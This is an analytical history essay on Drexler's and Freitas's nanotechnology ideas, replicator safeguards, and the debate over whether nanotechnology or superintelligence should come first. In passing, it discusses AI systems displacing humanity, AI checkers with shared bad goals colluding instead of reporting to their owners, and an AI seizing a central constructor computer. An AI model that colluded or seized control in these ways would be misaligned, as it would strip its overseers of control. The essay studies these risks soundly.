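In chapters 5 (on thinking machines) and 11 (on destruction) of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing and AI would speed each other up, and that whoever had them first could gain overwhelming power. He also thought people would be able to build dangerous replicators before they could build defences against them.

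### Two technologies that speed each other up

In the fifth chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler distinguished "technical" AI, which does science and engineering, from "social" AI, which deals with people and might pass for a person in conversation. His argument needs only technical AI. An early example was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used to evolve successful fleets for a naval-war game. Drexler expected later programs to design molecular machines.

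Drexler argued that design programs would bring assemblers sooner, and that assemblers would then build much smaller and faster computers to run those programs. He estimated that the programs could think about a million times faster than people, because electrical signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, which move at less than 100 metres a second. A machine equal to a team of engineers would then do a year of the team's thinking in half a minute. But this comparison covers only hardware. It doesn't show that anyone could write the software, and faster thinking wouldn't shorten a laboratory test that takes a week.

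Drexler thought that AI systems able to build better AI systems would then cause "an explosion of capability", with effects that would be hard to anticipate. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, which relied on design alone, but Drexler added a way to make the hardware that each better design would need.

### Design-ahead

A country that invents a new weapon normally needs years to turn it into a military force, because it has to build factories and train suppliers. Drexler expected assemblers to remove most of this delay. Assemblers would build with atoms, whose properties are already known, so engineers could design products before any assembler existed, which he called design-ahead. Once the first assembler worked, it could multiply within days and start building these designs, which might be existing weapons in stronger materials or programmable "germs". The first state to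 reach this point could therefore "rapidly create a decisive military force", an idea that later writers on AI called a decisive strategic advantage.

Drexler said that with swift replicators, a lag of a single day could be fatal. Whether he was right depends on how fast the machines copy themselves. At his 1986 figure of 1,000 seconds per copy, they could double 86 times in a day, growing by a factor of about 10^26, so the leader would run out of raw material long before the day was over. The crude assembler in *Nanosystems* needs 28 hours per copy, so a day's lead would give less than a twofold advantage. A month's lead would still give an advantage of about 50 million to one, if materials and energy held out.

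*My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes a more basic objection. Drexler argued carefully that advanced nanotechnology is possible, but his only reason to expect it suddenly was that someone who had all of it could do many things quickly. Jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, yet the first nation with any industry could not conquer the world. Design-ahead explains why products would soon follow a general-purpose assembler, but not why the assembler itself would arrive in one jump. Drexler's proposed route went through protein machines and at least one further generation, and rivals could watch and copy each stage. They could also design ahead, and anyone's untested designs might fail on the first attempt.

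### Accidents, displacement and states

The first danger in the eleventh chapter is an accident with replicators. Drexler warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time might crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria able to eat almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People who followed nanotechnology already called this the "gray goo problem". Drexler explained that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that the name was meant to convey that they could outcompete living things and still be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass.

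Drexler supported this warning with an analogy, and Freitas supplied a calculation in 2000. Early transistor computers beat the best vacuum-tube computers because transistors were better devices, and Drexler expected early assembler-based replicators to beat organisms because they too would be built from better devices. But besides good leaves, a plant needs to be able to find scarce elements, repair itself and survive the weather. An artificial rival would have to do all of this with full closure, using only what it found outdoors. Drexler's analogy makes such a machine conceivable, but is little help in estimating how hard it would be to build.

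The second danger Drexler described is that AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to push humanity aside, depending on their natures and goals. He expected that AI systems working together would out-think whole societies. His remedy was to make them "law-abiding citizens". The passage is only a few paragraphs long and does not describe how an AI would take power.

Drexler gave far more space to the third danger, what states might do with either technology. Nuclear weapons can destroy a territory but can't help a state govern it, whereas tiny machines could watch a population and drug or alter it, and AI systems could listen to every conversation. He also thought states might stop needing human labour, which has always given rulers a reason to keep most of their subjects alive. With assemblers to do the physical work and AI systems to replace engineers, administrators and even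 leaders, a state "could prosper while discarding anyone". Drexler thought a totalitarian state might then kill its people instead of enslaving them.

In this scenario, AI and molecular manufacturing together make human beings unnecessary, but a government is still in control. Later arguments about superintelligence involve the same two technologies, but with the AI in control instead of a government.

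### Dangerous replicators come first

Drexler thought a period of danger was unavoidable, because dangerous replicators would be much simpler to design than systems that could stop them, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system". A replicator has to feed and copy itself, while a defence has to recognise and destroy every kind of replicator an enemy might invent. The defences would also have to be built by assemblers, so nobody could build them until dangerous replicators were already possible. Designing them in advance would help, but he did not expect it to eliminate the period of danger.

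His strategy therefore depends on the leaders developing a working defence before any hostile or reckless group also has assemblers, and causing no disaster themselves in the meantime. Each of Drexler's safeguards is a way to prevent accidents, keep assemblers from such groups for longer or develop the defence sooner.

Drexler's safeguards against accidents are the most convincing. Freitas and Merkle credit *Engines of Creation* with the first discussion of such measures for molecular replicators. Drexler proposed to keep replicators behind several walls or in space, and to give each one a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies. If a replicator of a billion atoms escaped with twenty rounds of copying left, its line would end at about a million machines, weighing some 20 billionths of a gram in total. Designers could also make replicators depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found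 only in the laboratory. The NASA team had treated such a gap in closure as an obstacle, but Drexler wanted to use it to keep replicators from multiplying outside the laboratory.

A mutation might disable the counter or remove the need for the vitamin. Drexler proposed giving each replicator several copies of its instructions, which it would compare and correct. He added that most computer programs fail when altered at random, so replicators would not evolve unless their designers had made them able to. These are good reasons to think a careful builder could avoid an accident, but the safeguards offer no protection against someone who deliberately leaves out the counter. Drexler called theft and abuse "a different and greater problem".

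### Buying time

Drexler wanted to give the public limited assemblers, which would make only the products in their programs, so that people would be less tempted to steal assemblers or develop new ones. A limited assembler might grow a house or a car but could not make weapons or unrestricted replicators. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of a later popular book, turns this idea into a system of product approval, in which an experimental device becomes cheap and abundant after it passes a regulator's inspection. The scheme works only while nobody can reprogram the machines. Drexler thought reprogramming them would require special tools built by assemblers. Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely.

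Drexler imagined a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb. The user moves a simulated arm on a screen, and a computer in the base makes a real arm repeat the motions in a chamber no wider than a human hair. Around the chamber are layers of sensors, an explosive charge and a thick diamond shell. If anyone tries to break in, the charge heats the contents until nothing can survive. He wrote that people could use these laboratories to test even voracious replicators in complete safety, and that hobbyists would share programs for their gadgets.

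A sealed laboratory keeps matter in, but it has to let information out to be useful. Someone who perfected a voracious replicator inside it would therefore leave with a tested design, which they could build with the first unrestricted assembler that anyone stole or made. Drexler expected sealed laboratories to speed up work on defences, and they probably would. But they would also give attackers a safe place to practise, and by his own account attackers have the easier task.

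Drexler also suggested that the leaders destroy their records of how they had made the first assemblers. If they had started from protein machines, those would soon be obsolete, so destroying the protein designs would hinder imitators without slowing the leaders down. He called this and the other measures delaying tactics, because other groups would eventually rediscover the route. Only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could prevent that, and he thought such policing would be about as dangerous as the problem it was supposed to solve.

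### Active shields

Drexler proposed the active shield as a lasting defence in case everyone eventually has to live alongside hostile replicators. It would be an automated system that hunts dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt germs. Engineers, hobbyists and design programs would first stage small battles in sealed laboratories, some inventing threats and others defences. They would then test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space. Drexler thought AI could greatly shorten this work, since systems that ran a million times faster than human engineers could do a million years of design in one year. His defence therefore depends on having powerful and trustworthy AI first.

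Drexler argued that shields were possible because similar defences already exist. Cells resist viruses, bodies resist bacteria, and police resist criminals. In each case the two sides consist of similar things, so the attacker has no built-in advantage, while the defender has prepared positions, local knowledge and larger reserves. He admitted that such defences often fail, but inferred from their successes that attackers have no permanent advantage.

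The inference is weak for several reasons. The animals alive today descend from those whose defences worked well enough, so looking only at them leaves out the lineages that died out. When an immune system fails, one animal dies and the species usually survives, but the failure of a planet-wide shield could leave no survivors. Many germs also spread better if their host stays alive for a while, and a weapon designed to kill everything would not be limited in this way. Finally, natural attackers and defenders evolved together, whereas Drexler's own warning about grey goo rests on the claim that existing organisms would be helpless against a new kind of attacker. The comparison gives some reason to think that an established shield could hold, but little reason to think that anyone could establish it in time.

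Immune systems also attack the bodies they are meant to protect, and a shield that mistook a harmless machine or organism for a threat could do something similar everywhere at once. Drexler's example of a shield using conventional technology was a system in space that would fire automatically at any mass launch of missiles, whichever side had launched them. He thought it would threaten nobody because no general would command it from day to day. A critic writing for Nanotechnology Now in February 2004 argued that handing such a decision to a program would expose everyone to computer error or to malice by whoever influences the program, because a decision that has to be immediate leaves no time to check whether the attack is real. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* takes up the idea of shields again under the name "Multipolar Active Shields".

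### The leading force

Drexler used the term "leading force" for whoever would develop assemblers first, and assumed that one government or a group of governments would control it. He then asked readers to pretend that "we", the good guys, could set its policy. He meant the cooperating democracies, which led the world in software and biotechnology in 1986.

In the twelfth chapter he explained why he saw no better option. If individual researchers abstain, others continue the work. Citizens can stop research only where they hold power, so a successful campaign in the democracies would give the lead to a more repressive state. A worldwide ban would be fairer but, he thought, almost impossible to define or enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants, but there is no sharp line between biochemistry and nanotechnology or between ordinary computing and AI, and inspectors could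 not find microscopic machines or hidden software. He expected a balance of power to be unstable, for the same reason that lay behind his remark about a day's lag. Unless it produced shields, joint development with the Soviet Union would leave both sides armed and unprotected, like two gunmen with their weapons drawn. He did want to offer the Soviets a part in developing shields.

These objections to a ban are strong, but they don't make the leading force trustworthy. Drexler himself compared states to organisms that act in ways neither voters nor leaders control. He proposed building open institutions with checks and balances, and pointed out that democracies are "fairly tame" even though they can already destroy continents. But they became tame while they still needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and he expected the new technologies to end that need. The precedent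 therefore comes from conditions he thought would disappear. His call for openness is also hard to reconcile with his plan to keep the first assemblers secret and destroy the records.

The two chapters are also in tension with each other. In the eleventh, Drexler wrote that the leading force would probably use its temporary military advantage to stop any opponent from catching up. Shields would then face only what attackers could gather in secret, instead of the resources of half a continent. In the twelfth, he argued that rivals would have no reason to attack as long as the democracies did not threaten any government's control of its own territory. But a government would have good reason to feel threatened if it were never allowed to catch up and foreign machines policed its territory for replicators. Drexler feared that the Soviet Union might strike early if it discovered a secret programme.

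Writers close to Drexler saw the difficulty. Mark Gubrud, in a paper on the Foresight Institute's website, warned that relying on unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for its next great war. He preferred an international security system, though he conceded that such arms control would need unprecedented cooperation and could easily collapse. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes a future in which Japan leads in molecular manufacturing, Europe races to overtake it and the United States comes from behind. The democracies in this future are rivals, so they can't act as one leading force, and none of them can go slowly without falling behind.

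### Machines that check one another

Drexler was more optimistic about AI than about states. His argument began with redundancy, which he illustrated with a bridge that needs five cables to stand. Each cable breaks about once a year and takes a day to repair. With six cables, the bridge lasts about ten years before a second cable breaks during a repair. With ten cables, it falls only if six are broken at once, and Drexler put its expected life at over ten million years. The calculation assumes that the cables fail independently. If all ten have the same flaw, the spares give almost no protection, so he also recommended design diversity, in which separate teams solve the same problem in different ways and the machines vote on the answer.

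He thought an AI could work on the same principle. Some parts would make unreliable guesses and others would discard the bad ones. One part would serve as a conscience by rejecting proposed actions on ethical grounds. He compared this to science, where rival proposals and criticism make the field as a whole more reliable than any one scientist. He expected such systems to think a million times faster than people, which would also give them more time for second thoughts. He concluded that people could make AI trustworthy, "at least by human standards", and could use AI systems to check and balance one another.

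This is a good argument about mistakes, because they differ from one system to another and an honest checker will try to find them. It is weaker if the systems have the wrong goals. Several AI systems trained in the same way may share a bad goal, and a majority vote will then confirm it. They may also gain more by cooperating with each other than by reporting each other to their owners. Extra time to think helps a system with the wrong goals as much as one with the right goals.

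Drexler's second proposal in the chapter was that an automated engineering system could be an "Agora", a marketplace of many simple programs that sell one another services. One program might suggest a design change and another might analyse it. Such a system need not resemble a person, and the proposal does not depend on giving a machine a conscience. Since different people would write the parts and many computers would run them, he thought no group could easily seize the whole system.

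More than thirty years later, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developed a similar idea into a general account of advanced AI. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually assume a single mind that rationally pursues a goal, a model based on idealised human decision-makers. He proposed starting instead from how people develop and use AI systems. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), give the argument in steps. Research and development produces AI systems, which perform tasks. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so AI can automate it, and the technology then improves itself recursively. The end point is "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can provide any service, including developing new services.

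Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services account keeps the explosion of capability from 1986, but it now happens across a whole industry instead of inside one machine that rewrites itself. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes a service as delivering a bounded result for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A system that finishes its task and stops has little occasion to gather power. Agents, or systems that pursue goals over time, can still exist in this account. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler called them "a class of service-providing products", which people may choose to build but do not need for progress.

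Drexler's reason for optimism changed between 1986 and 2019. In 1986 he expected powerful AI systems that might displace people, and wanted to civilise them by giving them a conscience and rivals to watch them. By 2019 he thought people could have the benefits of superintelligence without building such a system. This avoids having to trust a single powerful mind, but it depends on what people choose to build. Someone who wants an AI to earn money with little supervision is asking for an agent with an open-ended goal, and many people would pay for one. In the blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reader who had discussed the model with Drexler several times calls the ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions.

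Drexler returned to the report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, after large language models had transformed the field. He judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not anticipated. Even if he is right, a government with a full set of AI services could still use them to watch its population or replace its workers, the danger he gave the most space in his 1986 warning.

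## Freitas's medical nanorobots and catalogue of replicators, 1996 to 2004

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler had calculated general capabilities, such as how stiff a molecular arm could be and how many reactions a mill could carry out per second. Robert Freitas, who had worked on NASA's lunar factory, used the book's components to design specific machines. In 1995 and 1996 he designed the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell, and worked out its size, power supply, computer and likely failures. A biomedical journal published the design in 1998. A specific design is easier to check than a general capability because all its parts have to fit into a stated volume and run on a stated amount of power. Nobody has built a respirocyte or any of Freitas's other medical robots, so all their performance figures come from calculations.

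### An artificial red blood cell

Freitas (2002), in *Respirocytes*, started from the simplest possible device, a microscopic tank that releases compressed oxygen into the blood. He rejected it because a cubic centimetre of such tanks would be empty in two minutes if the patient had no working red cells. The tanks would also leave carbon dioxide in the blood, which becomes acidic as the gas builds up. An artificial red cell therefore has to carry both gases, releasing carbon dioxide and taking on oxygen each time it passes through the lungs.

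The respirocyte is a diamondoid sphere one micrometre across, with 18 billion structural atoms. It has to be small because the narrowest capillaries are about 4 micrometres wide, and natural red cells fold in half to get through them. But the wall takes up a larger share of a smaller sphere, and Freitas settled on one micrometre as the best compromise. One tank holds oxygen, another carbon dioxide, and a third water as ballast. He thought flawless diamond could work at 100,000 atmospheres, but he chose 1,000 because a burst becomes more likely and more violent as the pressure rises.

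The sorting devices from *Nanosystems* fill and empty the tanks. Each is a rotor, a disc with binding pockets around its rim. As the disc turns, a pocket picks up an oxygen molecule from the blood and carries it inside, where a rod pushes it out into the tank. Turning the disc backwards empties the tank.

| | Natural red cell | Respirocyte |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Disc 7.8 micrometres across | Sphere 1 micrometre across |
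| Oxygen molecules it can hold | 1.08 billion | 1.51 billion |
| Oxygen molecules it can deliver | About 270 million | 1.51 billion |
| Number needed to supply a man's body | 28.5 trillion | 5.36 trillion |

An injection of about 5.6 cubic centimetres would contain the 5.36 trillion respirocytes. With a one-litre dose, the largest Freitas considered probably safe, a person at rest could hold their breath for 3.8 hours.

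In *Species Respirocytes* (2000), Freitas wrote that a respirocyte can deliver 236 times more oxygen per unit volume than natural red cells. That factor appears to count all the oxygen in a red cell, although a red cell releases only about a quarter of what it holds. By his own figures for usable oxygen, the factor would be more than 900.

The respirocyte burns glucose from the blood with oxygen from its own tank. Each of the twelve pumping stations around its equator has its own power plant of 0.3 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). Freitas wrote that any one station could fill the oxygen tank in ten seconds, about the time blood takes to pass through a capillary. This conflicts with his other figures. One plant supplies 3 picojoules in ten seconds, but the two full gas tanks store 24 between them, so filling one takes at least 12. To fill the tank in that time, the machine would need at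 least four plants working together, or it would have to use the pressure of the outgoing carbon dioxide to help pump the oxygen in. Freitas assumed similar energy recovery in a later design, and it is plausible in the lungs, where one gas leaves as the other enters. The discrepancy doesn't rule out the respirocyte, and readers can find it only because Freitas gave specific figures rather than a general claim that nanorobots will carry oxygen.

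A computer controls the pumps, reads the sensors and receives the doctor's commands, which travel through the body as pulses of pressure. Freitas thought a computer that processed 10,000 bits a second would be enough, roughly the capacity of an IBM 1620 from 1960.

### When respirocytes fail

Freitas gave every component of the respirocyte at least tenfold redundancy, including ten copies of the computer. A respirocyte that detects a jammed rotor or a leak switches to a backup, or shuts down and waits for removal. He estimated that an average one would last about twenty years before radiation disabled it. The only plausible cause of an explosion he found was a patient with a bleeding mouth grinding respirocytes between the teeth, which might feel fizzy if several thousand burst together. If one exploded in living tissue, its gas would form a bubble 6 micrometres across, about 2 per cent of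 the volume of a typical cell, and the body would absorb it almost at once.

These calculations mostly treat the machines one at a time. If all twelve power plants in a respirocyte jam in the on position, it gives off 7.3 picowatts, and the surrounding water absorbs the heat without warming up. But the one-litre dose contains 954 trillion respirocytes. If a faulty command or a software error jammed all of them on, they would give off about 7 kilowatts, roughly seventy times as much heat as a resting person, until they ran short of glucose or oxygen. As with the cables of Drexler's bridge, the spares protect only against independent faults, and identical machines that respond to the same signal can all fail together.

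### An artificial white blood cell

Freitas's microbivore would kill bacteria in the bloodstream. The Foresight Institute (2001) reported on the design when he first released it, and he published a journal version as *Microbivores* (2005). The machine would be a flattened sphere 3.4 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres thick, contain 610 billion structural atoms, and use up to 200 picowatts.

Receptors on the microbivore's surface bind to molecules on the coat of the target species. Nine such markers, each present or absent, could in principle distinguish 2^9 = 512 kinds of bacteria. After a match, telescoping arms 2.5 times as long as Drexler's pass the bacterium along the surface to an opening at the front. Blades mince it, forty kinds of enzymes and related molecules break the pieces down into sugars, amino acids and other small molecules, and a piston pushes these out at the back. The whole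 cycle takes thirty seconds. Freitas calculated that microbivores would work up to a thousand times faster than natural white cells, even when antibiotics help the white cells.

Freitas called the paper "neither a complete design nor a formal design proposal". He wanted to show that all the necessary systems would fit into the volume and run on the available power. A design that failed this test would be impossible, so passing it is some evidence that the design could work. But the calculation assumes the blades, arms and artificial enzymes exist, and someone would have to make each of them before it mattered whether they fit.

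These machines would not have to be intelligent. Freitas and Merkle estimated that a respirocyte needs about a thousand computer operations a second, a microbivore about a million, and a human-equivalent AI 10^13 to 10^15. Partly for this reason, they expected replicators to arrive before AI.

### Counted doses from a factory

The microbivore paper takes many of its figures from *Nanomedicine*, which Freitas describes as the first book-length technical discussion of nanotechnology's medical uses. The first volume (1999) covers basic capabilities, including how a machine a few micrometres across could sense, move, communicate and power itself inside a body. It is detailed enough to describe a rotating whisk for liquefying the inside of a bacterium, with four tines, each half a micrometre long, and a bumper that stops it from hitting the cell wall. The next volume (2003) covers biocompatibility,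 or how the body and the machines would affect each other.

Freitas did not want medical robots to copy themselves. In the microbivore paper he compared them with phages, viruses that infect bacteria and that doctors have tried as medicines. Phages multiply inside the patient, and one phage in an *E. coli* cell becomes 100 to 200 in about half an hour, so a small dose can be enough. In one experiment he cites, 10,000 phages saved mice from a million bacteria that otherwise killed every animal. But phages also mutate, and he worried that genes from strains selected to evade the spleen might spread to other species.

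Robots that can't multiply avoid this risk. A factory makes them and a doctor injects a known number, which can then only fall. Freitas and Merkle add that such a device is smaller, simpler and better suited to its task, because it doesn't need the machinery to copy itself. Doctors could also remove the robots. To remove respirocytes, they would pass the patient's blood through a gentle centrifuge and signal the machines to adjust their ballast until they floated freely in the plasma. The blood cells would move outwards, and a fine filter would then catch the respirocytes.

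The disadvantage is that someone has to make the whole dose. An arm that places a million atoms a second would need five hours to build a single respirocyte. The example factory in *Nanosystems* could produce the standard dose, which weighs about two grams when empty, in seven seconds. But that factory contains an enormous number of molecular machines, and building the first one would probably require machines that make more machines. Freitas's approach may therefore still need replication for manufacturing, even though the nanorobots don't replicate inside the patient.

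Freitas's medical nanorobots can't replicate, so they are of limited use in an argument about runaway machines. Writers on AI risk have instead mostly cited his 2000 paper on how fast replicators could consume living matter.

### A catalogue of replicators

Freitas wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) with Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist known for his work on cryptography. "Kinematic" refers to physical machines with moving parts, as in von Neumann's first model, and these are the book's main subject. According to the Foresight Institute's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines book now free online*, the book describes every self-replicating system publicly known by 2004, whether proposed or built, and cites more than 3,200 works. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of a later history, ranks it among the most comprehensive reviews of the field. Freitas and Merkle note that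 LEGO robots had copied themselves in the laboratory by 2004. These robots started from ready-made parts, like the robots that plug in each other's fuses.

Freitas and Merkle first sort manufacturing systems by what they can make. Nearly all existing factories make other products but not more factories. A virus makes only copies of itself. NASA's team wanted the lunar factory to make both copies of itself and other products, and Freitas and Merkle expect future factories to do the same.

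Their full classification describes a replicator by 137 properties in twelve groups, such as whether it has its own computer, where it stores its materials and whether it can evolve. They count more than 10^70 possible kinds of replicator, an average of just over three options per property. This count is not very informative, since some properties exclude others and nobody knows how many combinations would work. The list of properties is more useful, because it breaks the question of whether replicators are dangerous into separate design decisions.

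One of these decisions is how much closure to give the machine. Freitas and Merkle point out that few replicators have full closure, and that even humans lack it because they need vitamin C from food, which is easy enough to find that they reproduce anyway. A gap in closure therefore makes a replicator safe only if the missing item doesn't occur outdoors.

### Taking away the plans

A free-living replicator has to carry its own plans, but in the broadcast architecture an outside computer holds the plans and directs many molecular constructors. Freitas and Merkle recount that by the end of 1992 Merkle had reduced his constructors to what he called "gutless wonders", barely able to follow an instruction to move an arm one nanometre to the left. They compare this arrangement to a cell, whose nucleus sends RNA instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. Unlike the nucleus, which moves with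 the cell, the computer would stay in the laboratory.

The assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed between 2000 and 2003 contains about 204 million atoms, nearly all of them carbon, and can operate only in a specially prepared environment. Pulses of sound drive a single piston, which supplies both power and instructions. If a technician poured a trillion of these assemblers down a drain, they could not multiply there as bacteria might, because they would have no instructions, no power and none of the molecules they build with.

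Someone who wanted a free-living version could put the plans back. Freitas and Merkle estimate that the human genome, excluding repeats and non-coding regions, contains less than 100 million bits. At the storage density Freitas assumed for the microbivore, a plan of that length would take up 0.02 cubic micrometres, and a computer to read it would take up another 0.01. Together they would fill less than a tenth of the volume of an *E. coli* bacterium.

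Depending on supplied materials is probably the stronger safeguard. An assembler that receives ready-made molecules needs only fairly simple chemistry, whereas one that uses soil or seawater has to make those molecules itself. But manufacturers might weaken this safeguard for commercial reasons. Merkle expected early assemblers to depend almost completely on supplied compounds, and later ones to make any compounds they could produce more cheaply themselves.

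The Foresight Guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft in 1999 and 2000, recommend encrypting the plans of any replicator that carries them. In von Neumann's account of mutation, some copying errors change the product but leave the machine able to reproduce. If the encryption makes any error scramble the whole text, a faulty copy can't build anything, so no line of slightly altered machines can begin. The guidelines also require that replicators be unable to copy themselves in the natural environment. Dyson, who had warned of ecological disaster in 1972, thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious".

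Freitas and Merkle wanted governments to ban any replicator without such safeguards. Against people who broke the ban, they relied on defences like those used against germs, much as Drexler had relied on his active shields. The broadcast architecture protects well against accidents, but it gives complete control of the constructors to whoever runs the central computer, including an AI system that has gained access to it.

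## Which should come first, nanotechnology or superintelligence, 1997 to 2018

Drexler argued in 1986 that AI and molecular manufacturing would speed each other up. Anyone who accepted this had reason to expect the two technologies to arrive close together and to care which came first. If assemblers came first, people would have almost unlimited computing power for developing superintelligence, perhaps in the middle of an arms race. If superintelligence came first, it could develop assemblers itself and would largely decide what happened to them. From 1997, several writers tried to work out which order was more likely or which was safer.

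### Arms races with replicators

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) is about war between states. It contains an early use of the term "artificial general intelligence", which later became the usual name for AI with broad, human-level ability. Gubrud meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any phase of industrial or military work. They would not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

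Gubrud thought that people, rather than materials or technology, had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. Workers get tired, make mistakes and object to futile arms races. If AI replaced them, a state's arms industry could run and expand on its own. He pointed out that a fully automated industry is potentially self-replicating even without assemblers, though it would copy itself more slowly. He therefore thought AI alone could create much the same military dangers as nanotechnology.

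Gubrud described these dangers using two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a state can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if a state can gain one by striking first. Replicators would make arms races unstable because their number doubles each generation. If a generation takes fifteen minutes, a state that starts an hour late is four generations behind, and its rival has sixteen times as many machines. The gap closes once both sides run short of materials or energy, which Gubrud thought might take only hours with mature systems. But the leading state might attack before then, and a state that feared falling behind would want to start early and in secret.

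Crises would be most unstable in places that no state owns, such as the oceans and near-Earth orbit. Gubrud imagined both sides filling these places with small weapons, so that hostile machines were mixed together. As their numbers grew, the distance between opposing machines would shrink, and so would the time an attack took. A warning can't travel faster than light, so a side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the opposing force before the order to fire back arrived.

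Gubrud also expected nuclear deterrence to weaken. Replicators could dig deep shelters for whole populations, build interceptors in almost any number, and produce insect-sized devices that could creep into another country and disable its missiles. He concluded that "deterrence will become obsolete", but his analysis is more mixed. A threatened nuclear power could build hundreds of thousands of warheads, or millions with the help of nanotechnology, and radiation easily damages very small machines. He left open whether such arsenals would still deter rivals.

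In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) responded to such worries by arguing that arms races are not inevitable. Of about 200 countries, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two ran an open-ended race. But nuclear weapons are expensive and need rare materials, which weakens the precedent, since Gubrud's race begins because weapons have become almost free. Umbrello and Baum's argument about what states would choose to build is stronger. Most states have been moving towards accurate weapons that do less damage, and if these became cheap, nuclear powers might be more willing to give up their arsenals.

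Unlike Drexler, Gubrud doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead. He thought an early programme would cost far more than a slightly later one, so poorer rivals would be only a few years behind. He preferred assemblers to come early, while AI was still weak, because the world would have more time to adapt to self-replicating industry. In the worst case, he thought, both technologies would arrive together, or assemblers would arrive after people had worked out the software for advanced AI. AI systems would then speed up the design of new weapons, and assemblers would quickly build better computers for the AI.

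### The forecast that replicators would come first

In 2004, Freitas and Merkle predicted that "basic multifunctional replicators can be built long before an AI can be built". Their main reason was that an AI would need far more computing power. They estimated that a respirocyte would need about 10^3 operations a second and that robots for repairing cells might need 10^6 to 10^9. A human-equivalent mind would need between 10^13 and 10^15, at least ten billion times as many as a respirocyte.

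They made a similar comparison for memory. Descriptions of known replicators, including organisms and computer programs, took up between about 10^2 and 10^12 bits, while estimates for the human brain ran from about 10^9 to 10^20. These ranges overlap, so this comparison is weaker evidence. Finally, they cited evolution, in which the first replicators may have appeared about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, and human-level intelligence took more than 3.5 billion years longer.

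By 2026 capable AI systems were in everyday use, and nobody had built an assembler. AI is far ahead, and replicators did not come long before it. People still dispute whether any AI system is equivalent to a human mind, so a strict defender of the forecast could say that replicators might still come first.

The flaw in Freitas and Merkle's argument was the premise that a machine which needs little computing is easy to build. The hard part of making a respirocyte is getting billions of atoms to bond in the right places, and that difficulty doesn't depend on the speed of its computer. The respirocyte also isn't a replicator, because Freitas designed it to be made in a factory. Freitas and Merkle's estimate of the computing a mind needs was not the problem, since a single chip of the kind that AI companies now use can carry out about 10^15 operations a second, the top of their range.

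The comparison of memory has the same flaw, because the length of a description does not measure the work needed to write it. Engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing out its contents. In training, a program adjusts billions of numbers in the system until it performs well on a vast set of examples. Chemists had no comparable procedure for finding all the reactions that an assembler needs.

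The analogy with evolution also doesn't help predict whether nanotechnology or superintelligence will come first. On Earth, replicators had to come before minds, however difficult each was to produce, because natural selection can't begin until something copies itself, but engineers don't face that constraint.

Money probably mattered as well. Chipmakers could sell each improved generation of computers to customers who had no interest in AI, and AI researchers benefited from the improvements. Gubrud had predicted that, without a compelling military threat, nanotechnology research would have to be justified by immediate payoffs. That was a serious handicap for molecular manufacturing, because developers would have little to sell until they had a working assembler.

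### Bostrom's case for superintelligence first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted the opposite order from Gubrud. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or to cut back its potential drastically and for good. He then ranked the ways in which a sudden disaster might cause extinction, roughly from most to least probable:

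1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are unknowingly living
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered germ
6. An accident with nanotechnology, or grey goo

Bostrom listed several other causes and offered the order as a basis for discussion. He put misuse of nanotechnology first because, like Drexler, he thought destructive replicators would be easier to develop than active shields and hard to regulate. He put accidents lower because careful engineers could prevent them. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that superintelligence might also leave people alive but lock in a poor future, either because its makers gave it faulty goals or because it served only its owners. The list therefore does not show that he thought nanotechnology more dangerous than AI overall.

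Bostrom doubted that any ban could permanently stop a feasible technology with large commercial value. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrived, and therefore the order in which they arrived. Under a policy he called differential technological development, people would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, governments could fund vaccines and sensors while delaying research that would help someone make biological weapons.

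Bostrom thought superintelligence was especially worth speeding up because it would accelerate all of nanotechnology, including defences, and so shorten the period when dangerous replicators existed but adequate defences did not. Nanotechnology, in his view, would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also described a bad version of that period, in which one laboratory has built an assembler, others are close behind, and designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet. He argued that a coalition of states should then restrict assemblers until defences were ready, put pressure on any country that refused to join, and as a last resort attack it.

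A year later, Bostrom put the argument more simply in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). If superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk in any case. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both. He concluded that the safest course was to develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

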